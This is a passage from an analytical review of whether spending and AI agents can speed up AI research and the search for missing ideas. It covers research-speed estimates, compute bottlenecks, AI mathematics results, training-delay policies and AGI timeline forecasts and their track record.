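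Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. Jones's formula partly explains why. With a λ of 0.5, a laboratory would need 100 times as many people to match the effect of making everyone ten times as fast, and the formula leaves out the difficulty of managing them. If Cotra is right, money can now buy a speed-up in research that it could not buy before.

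A researcher who works ten times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose each idea takes ten weeks to think out and program, and two weeks to test. Doing the first part ten times as fast cuts the cycle from twelve weeks to three, so the laboratory can try four times as many ideas. If an idea takes only two days to prepare and still takes two weeks to test, the same speed-up lets the laboratory try only 13% more. The gain is largest for ideas that require a lot of thought, provided AI can do that thinking.

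Direct evidence of the speed-up is limited. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, the factor is 2.83, the square root of eight. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and agents may well write longer code than people do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised questions about an earlier survey of employees' own estimates, including exactly what employees were asked and how long they spent answering.

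Cotra's result also depends heavily on the assessment's main figure. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.4 times as fast and methods previously contributed half of it, methods must improve 1.8 times as fast. That takes about 3.2 times the labour, which is close to Kwa's figure and far less than ten times.

### The computers behind the speed-up

Cotra assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, and the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

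progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also raises experiment compute K-fold, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of this and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute and leaving 20% unexplained.

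METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because a company can use more compute for experiments without using more to train its main models. The interviews give Tadepalli some support. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR didn't expect a serious shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months, but Tadepalli takes that to mean Anthropic can get more.

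If he is right, the researchers' speed-up is also much smaller than Cotra calculated. The table assumes that methods previously contributed half of overall progress, and it leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

| Overall progress | Required pace of better methods | Labour needed if experiment compute stays on its old path | Labour needed if experiment compute keeps up with labour |
|---|---|---|---|
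| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

Tadepalli's weak assumption is that each additional chip costs the company the same. In practice, the company has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from training and paying customers. Barlark reports that, by Tadepalli's own calculation, the full 80% would be attributable to AI if the cost of another chip rose 2.5-fold with every doubling. More than 44% would also be attributable to AI if Anthropic had been slow to move chips to experiments, but Tadepalli doubts that a leading laboratory would leave this undone for a year.

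He inferred the increase in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do and has not observed it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped this part midway. Anthropic has since proposed reporting how it allocates compute. Monthly figures for experiment compute, compared with agent use, would show whether the two rose together.

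The dispute is partly about words, because AI may have caused the purchases of compute that Tadepalli counts separately. What the next doubling will require matters more to anyone deciding how to spend money. On Cotra's account, a laboratory can keep accelerating by using better agents even if its supply of chips grows no faster than before, while on Tadepalli's it also needs many more chips.

### Four thousand years of thought in 88 hours

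METR's index can't show whether AI has brought any fundamental advance closer, because it would rise faster if refinements arrived several times as fast, even if new architectures arrived no sooner. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

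Mathematics shows more clearly what AI systems can do with hard problems, because anyone can see which problem they solved and how. According to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Patel estimated that one person working full time would need about 4,000 years to think that much.

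On that estimate, each hour of the run was equivalent to about 95,000 hours of human thinking, because 10,000 agents each worked about nine times as fast as a person. A single line of thought lasting the whole 88 hours would therefore correspond to about five months of one person's work. These numbers are rough because tokens are a crude measure of thinking, but they suggest that the solution, which could draw on modern mathematics, required an extremely wide search but not decades of consecutive thought. If Buckmaster is right that OpenAI's researchers had heard of his method, the 88 hours don't include the human work of finding it.

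Even with AI labour, money can buy more workers more easily than it can buy faster work. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, told Patel that models give better answers the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for a reply. OpenAI therefore runs many agents at once. Brown said this is less efficient than one agent thinking for longer, because no single agent has all the information, and that there is little good science on how well it works with thousands of agents.

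In some 2026 results, AI did more than search among known techniques. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. That is evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have already written. Whether the construction becomes a fundamental advance depends on what other mathematicians do with it.

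### Proving theorems and opening fields

The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes proving theorems from the rest of mathematics. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proofs, but sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields. Someone had to think of the Unique Games Conjecture before an AI system could prove it. Sanderson similarly distinguished proving the Riemann hypothesis through a whole new theory from proving it in other ways.

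Mathematicians disagree about how long this division of labour will last. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. They advise mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgement and vision, which people will presumably continue to supply. Litt (2026) assumes in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all aspects of the subject. That expectation is based on the trend of the last three years, so it doesn't answer Ord, who describes what the systems have done so far.

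Ord's line is also hard to draw in practice, because people have often opened new fields while trying to answer somebody else's question. Galois was working on the old problem of fifth-degree equations. The inventors of the transformer wanted a better translation system, and their design became a general architecture for language, images and much else. A system that only solves posed problems could also open a new field by accident, if its solution turns out to be useful elsewhere.

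Patel replies to Ord that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions, and that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models better, and deep learning has not required much new theory in fifteen years. Testing thousands of arbitrary recipes could therefore be very valuable to a laboratory, even though working through thousands of arbitrary conjectures would do little for mathematics. Patel thinks present systems suit this work because they are best at persisting and at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

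The transformer fits this description quite well, since it mostly combined parts that others had already published. Agents that read every paper and tested every promising combination might have found it in 2016. Backpropagation would have been even easier to find, since a literature search could have turned up Linnainmaa's thesis. It is less clear that such agents could have come up with attention, which Bahdanau based on his memory of how he translated texts at school.

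Testing thousands of designs also produces many false alarms. Suppose that agents propose 10,000 designs, one of which is as good as the transformer was, and that a small test wrongly approves 1% of the others. The laboratory is left with about 100 bad designs and the good one. If a larger test costs 100 times as much as a small one, testing all of these again costs about as much as the first round, which a rich laboratory can afford. But the method fails if the good design shows no advantage in the small test, because it never reaches the second round.

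Researchers in most other sciences can't test ideas nearly as cheaply. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study by Google and MIT that included a survey of 637 American and British researchers. They reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI research has the same problem, more agents will be worth less than more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli's argument implies.

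### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a score worth improving. Wu thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can't cheat. People also have to create the data and practice tasks behind those measures. On this view, a laboratory with a million agents still depends on the few people who know what the agents should aim for.

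Patel answered with several measures that don't depend on any particular kind of AI. One is a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, which is already the basis of the first stage of training. Others are how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Patel also suggested training a model only on text written before 1700 and seeing how quickly it could work out general relativity.

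These measures differ in how much they help find the ideas that may be missing. Prediction error is precise and takes little compute to measure, but years of using it to guide research haven't given models the ability to learn on the job. The video-game test comes much closer to what Sutskever and Tworek want, because it measures how much a system learns from little experience. But a laboratory would need a steady supply of new games, or the agents would end up with a model that is good at games and little else. The relativity test is too hard to guide a search, because a system either finds the theory or doesn't, and researchers couldn't tell which of two failed designs came closer.

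A smaller experiment would be more useful. Researchers could train a model on text from before mid-2016, give it computers, ask it for a better translation system, and see whether it designs one that uses attention without recurrence and how many worse designs it prefers. The original transformer was cheap to train, so the experiments would cost little, although keeping all later knowledge out of the training text would take care.

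Patel also replies that good learning methods are general, so they improve results on many measures. The inventors of the transformer tested it on translation, and developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming. Both then worked on many other tasks. If the next idea is equally general, an imperfect measure may be enough to find it. But these examples are all ideas that succeeded on the measures of their day. An idea that failed on them would have disappeared, as neural networks nearly did in the 1970s, and nobody could cite it as a counterexample.

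METR's assessment shows that measuring AI abilities is still hard, even for specialists. Its staff had eleven weeks and extraordinary access, but the best public measure they could offer was an index of benchmarks, and they said its connection with wider abilities was uncertain.

### Designs that programs have found

Programs have been designing parts of neural networks for about a decade, and some of their designs have held up in larger models. In 2021 a Google team that included Shazeer had an evolutionary program make random changes to a transformer and keep those that trained better. The result, Primer, was still a transformer, with two main changes, both small. It squared certain numbers between layers, and it mixed each query, key and value with those of neighbouring words. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched an ordinary transformer with about a third of the compute, and its advantage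 grew with scale. Karpathy's nanochat uses the squaring.

A learning method found by a machine has also beaten those designed by people, though in games. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* that a system had worked out its own rule for reinforcement learning from the experience of many agents in many simulated worlds. The rule did better than existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked in games that were not used to discover it.

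Language models can now propose the designs themselves. "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", a 2025 paper, describes agents that invented, programmed and tested 1,773 designs in 20,000 GPU-hours, of which 106 beat the human designs chosen for comparison. All of them were forms of attention that need less computation, and the models had at most a few hundred million parameters. MiniMax gave up an attention method of this kind that had also looked good in small tests, so these results are weak evidence about full-size models. The same year, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to rewrite programs, found faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The laboratories keep their best designs secret, so outsiders can't tell how much further their agents have got since.

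An older search shows how a human assumption can limit a machine. In November 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used one network to design others. For language, it produced a recurrent unit that predicted text better than the LSTM. Seven months later, their colleagues published the transformer. Zoph and Le's program could not have found it with any amount of computing power, because they had set it up to propose only recurrent designs. Today's agents can write any program, so nobody has to limit the search in advance. But the agents learned what a promising design looks like from papers by people, most of whom now work on transformers.

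## What forecasts assume about turning capital into progress

The main forecasting models describe AI research with versions of Charles Jones's formula, in which more money, people or compute always brings some further progress. They therefore assume that spending brings missing ideas sooner, and they have no variable for a blind spot that researchers and their AI agents share.

The simplest kind of forecast extrapolates AI companies' revenue without considering what they would have to invent to keep it growing. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes this method. The leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025 and growing about fourfold annually. On that trend, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031.

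### From dollars to automated tasks

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, connects spending to results through effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If methods become three times as efficient, each existing chip does the work of three. Companies can raise effective compute by buying chips or by paying for research on better chips or methods. For methods, GATE uses Jones's formula with spending on software research in place of the number of researchers. A user who thinks people are the bottleneck can lower the exponent λ, so additional money achieves less.

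The model then converts effective compute into automation. The user chooses how much effective compute it would take to automate every task in the economy, and how far below that level automation begins. Between those two levels, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks. Suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, and full automation is four tenfold increases away. Each increase adds 22.5 percentage points, so AI can do 55% of tasks after two. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034.

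Progress in this calculation does not depend on any particular idea. A user who believes that an idea is missing can raise the amount of compute needed for full automation, but enough spending will still reach it. The user can instead lower GATE's ceiling on the efficiency of methods. That would resemble a field stuck with an inadequate architecture, but the ceiling never rises, so the model can't show what happens if the missing idea is found later. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply of data and the difference between parallel and serial work. GATE also treats a better method as equally useful at every scale, whereas the experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest that most of the gain depended on scale.

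### Coders, experiments and taste

The AI Futures Project models the work inside a laboratory in more detail. Programmers and AI agents write the code for experiments, and the available compute limits how many they can run. Total research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. This effort makes methods more efficient, though each gain is harder to get than the last. Better methods and more training compute then produce more capable models, which write more of the code and eventually choose better experiments than most of the staff.

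To estimate when coding would be fully automated, the group first extrapolated METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guess in August was a speed-up of 2, where 1 means no speed-up. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months and thought that full automation corresponded to a speed-up of about 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

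These calculations can represent a missing idea only as part of a smooth trend. The closest equivalent is research taste, which rises steadily with effective compute. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether the group should give new paradigms a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope. That would make the missing idea a separate step, as in the waiting-time examples.

The forecasters adjust the model's results to allow for some of what it omits. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the model's median date about a year and a half later and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. By August, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for a 10% chance of fully automated coding were only five months apart. For a 90% chance, Kokotajlo's date was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. A missing idea could explain part of that 40-year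 difference, but so could a shortage of chips or an error in the model.

A simpler model makes the assumption about new ideas easier to see. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters instead of 33. Its formula is

yearly gain in S = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

where S is the efficiency of methods, L is the number of researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks. When AI can do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when AI can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. Spending enters as a fixed schedule, in which staff doubles every year until 2029 and compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

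Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall". Kwa uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody makes an architectural breakthrough, and the laboratories find nothing new worth spending on. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore part of a caveat to the forecast, and the formula doesn't include a probability for it. Kwa also thinks one or two new ways to use more compute could keep progress going without a breakthrough.

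### What a six-week delay would cost

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

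The figure is so low because research continues during the delay. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use methods nearly 14% more efficient, so the company gets a later but better model. Two to three days is about a twentieth of six weeks, so the estimate assumes that almost all progress towards dangerous capabilities continues without the training run.

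A rule that slows the research itself has a larger effect. Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied to every new model from now on, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

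How far the six-week delay sets back progress depends on how researchers find the missing ideas. If the next advance depends on an idea that someone can think of without the training run, the delay doesn't set it back at all. If researchers can recognize the idea only in a run of that size, the advance comes six weeks later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next advance has to wait for this run, and that otherwise the setback is two and a half days. The expected setback is then more than ten days, about four times the model's figure.

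### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

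Erdil traced most of the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which a laboratory has a fixed supply of chips and of data from the outside world, but its AI systems find ways to use these more efficiently. This makes the systems better at research, and the loop continues until the laboratory has made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this. Without such a loop, companies would need more chips and data for further large gains, and there is a limit to how fast they can add them.

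*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives one reason to agree with him. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. If AI labour can replace experiment compute no more easily than that, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress in methods only about sixfold while compute stays fixed. There is no good estimate for AI research, and the two that Whitfill and Wu obtained support opposite conclusions.

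Erdil can therefore expect a wait of about 14 years without assuming that any idea is missing. Kokotajlo thinks present systems do lack something, but he still expects a short wait. He expects limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research.

### The abilities said to be missing

People who think AI needs a new idea usually mention continual learning, data efficiency or generalization. These overlap, since a system that generalized better would need fewer examples.

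In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he was unimpressed by most lists of deep learning's supposed limitations, because deep learning had overcome one after another for ten years. He made an exception for continual learning and data efficiency. There had been some progress on both, but he would not have been surprised if it was only a small fraction of what was needed to reach human level. He also thought that both might be only a few years away.

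He doubted, however, that AI systems need either ability to automate most AI research. A laboratory can compensate for slow learning by pooling the experience of all its deployed agents, having them keep large collections of notes, regularly updating the model's parameters, and building new practice tasks. If these substitutes are good enough, AI systems will take over the research first and then look for the missing idea themselves.

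Pooled experience helps most with work that many agents do repeatedly, and less with research problems that come up only once. Working out a new concept may consist largely of such one-time problems. Jerry Tworek's complaint about constant retraining suggests that the substitutes were still laborious when he left OpenAI. If they don't improve enough, people will have to find the idea, and it will matter a great deal whether money can speed them up.

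Many people had listed original insight in mathematics among the abilities AI still lacked, but AI systems showed it in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd had expected a larger gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's systems solved one in September 2026. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the next month used a construction that an expert judged completely new.

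There has been no comparable result for continual learning, data efficiency or generalization. In November, Kokotajlo still described data inefficiency as a limitation of current systems, and investors had just put more money into Flapping Airplanes, which is working on the problem. Fewer problems remain than a year ago, but they are close to what Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 was missing.

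Erdil expects that by next year AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop for games, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. If a system mastered games it had never seen with about as much practice as a person needs, that would be strong evidence that it was data-efficient and generalized well, but winning after a million practice rounds on each game would not be evidence of either.

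### When the dispute matters

The more likely it is that AGI needs a new idea, the more it matters whether money can speed up the search for one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that current methods will be enough to reach AGI by 2030. If they aren't, AGI requires a new idea, and such ideas arrive at a constant average rate of one every ten years. The chance that one arrives within five years of 2030 is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The total chance of AGI by 2035 is therefore 60% plus 39% of the remaining 40%, or 76%.

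If the field puts in ten times as much effort and λ is 0.5, the idea becomes 3.2 times as likely to arrive each year. The chance that it arrives within five years rises to 79%, and the chance of success by 2035 rises to 92%. The table shows the same calculation for someone with more confidence in current methods and for someone with less.

| Chance that current methods suffice by 2030 | Success by 2035 if additional effort doesn't help | Success by 2035 if it makes the idea 3.2 times as likely each year |
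|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 76% | 92% |
| 20% | 51% | 84% |

The dispute hardly matters in the first row, where settling it would change the forecast by only four percentage points. In the last row, it makes the difference between an even chance of success and a very likely one. The benefit of extra effort is proportional to the chance that AI needs a new idea, so it is twice as large in the last row as in the middle one.

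The effect of the additional effort also depends on the forecast date. If there is a 60% chance that current methods suffice, the effort raises the chance of success by 2031 only from 64% to 71%, because even a faster search would have had little time. By 2050 it adds only about five points, since the idea would probably have come anyway. The dispute therefore matters most for forecasts that look about five to ten years ahead, as many company and government plans do.

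If four of the ten years are a fixed delay, spent waiting for some precursor that nobody can speed up, the figures in the last row fall from 51% and 84% to 32% and 53%. But if AI researchers made the idea ten times as likely to be found in any given year, with no fixed delay, even someone who gave current methods a 20% chance should be more than 99% confident of success by 2035. This is roughly why Kokotajlo can take the missing abilities seriously without expecting a long wait.

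All these figures assume that spending doesn't affect the first column. But money also buys chips, data and refinements, which make it more likely that current methods will be enough by 2030. Even someone who thinks money can't speed up big ideas can accept this part of the case for spending.

### How past forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

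Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by December may have been too high.

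Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

At least one well-known forecast was too fast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August they put the pace at 70 to 90%.

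Some much older forecasts used computing power alone. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each compared the growth of computing with estimates of the human brain's computing power, and predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Those dates now look far better than most from that time, which gives some support to the view that computing power sets the pace. But Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. People are also more likely to remember forecasts that later looked good.

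### Current dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

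Such shifts can also come from changes to the forecasting model. In December 2025 the group had moved its forecast date for superhuman coding later by three to five years, mostly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up research. Kwa found that changing one uncertain parameter in that model, which controls how quickly longer tasks become easier, could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

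Dwarkesh Patel revised his forecast for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he expected AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, mainly because AI was progressing quickly in mathematics and he sees that work as similar to AI research.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
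|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | 2027 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| METR (Kwa), February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The milestones differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. For example, a company could replace its AI researchers years before robots could do all physical work.

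### What the forecasting record can show

Most of the underestimates concern how fast existing methods improve. In March 2025 Todd argued that four existing sources of progress would keep working until 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, giving models more time to think, and giving agents better tools. All four have kept working so far. Todd's early numbers were too low mainly because it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. A forecaster who underestimated that trend may still have been right about how often new architectures arrive.

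The record of rapid progress does bear on whether AI needs a new idea at all. Suppose someone starts with a 60% chance that current methods are enough, and thinks such rapid progress was twice as likely if they are enough as if they are not. That person should now put the chance at 75%. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of success by 2035 from 76% to 85% and reduces the benefit of additional effort from 16 percentage points to 10. Rapid progress can therefore make the dispute over whether new ideas can be sped up less important without giving either side better evidence.

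The faster trend may have come from a fundamental advance. It began around the time developers started training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Those who consider this a new learning method can credit the boom with a big idea that most forecasters had not allowed for. Others can reply that companies mainly combined reinforcement learning with language models, both of them old, once the models were good enough. Either way, it is one case, and researchers were already working on the combination before spending reached its present level.

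AI's record in mathematics is the hardest to reconcile with the view that new ideas are needed. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. People who thought new insights required a different kind of system were wrong about much of mathematics, which is a good reason to be less confident in similar claims about other abilities.

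The abilities AI gains first will tend to be those that don't require a fundamental advance. Suppose critics name ten missing abilities, of which seven need only more compute and training, while three need a fundamental advance. For several years, every ability AI gains will come from the seven, and the critics will be wrong each time. Someone who extrapolates from that record will expect the last three just as soon, even though the first seven provide no evidence of how long a fundamental advance takes.
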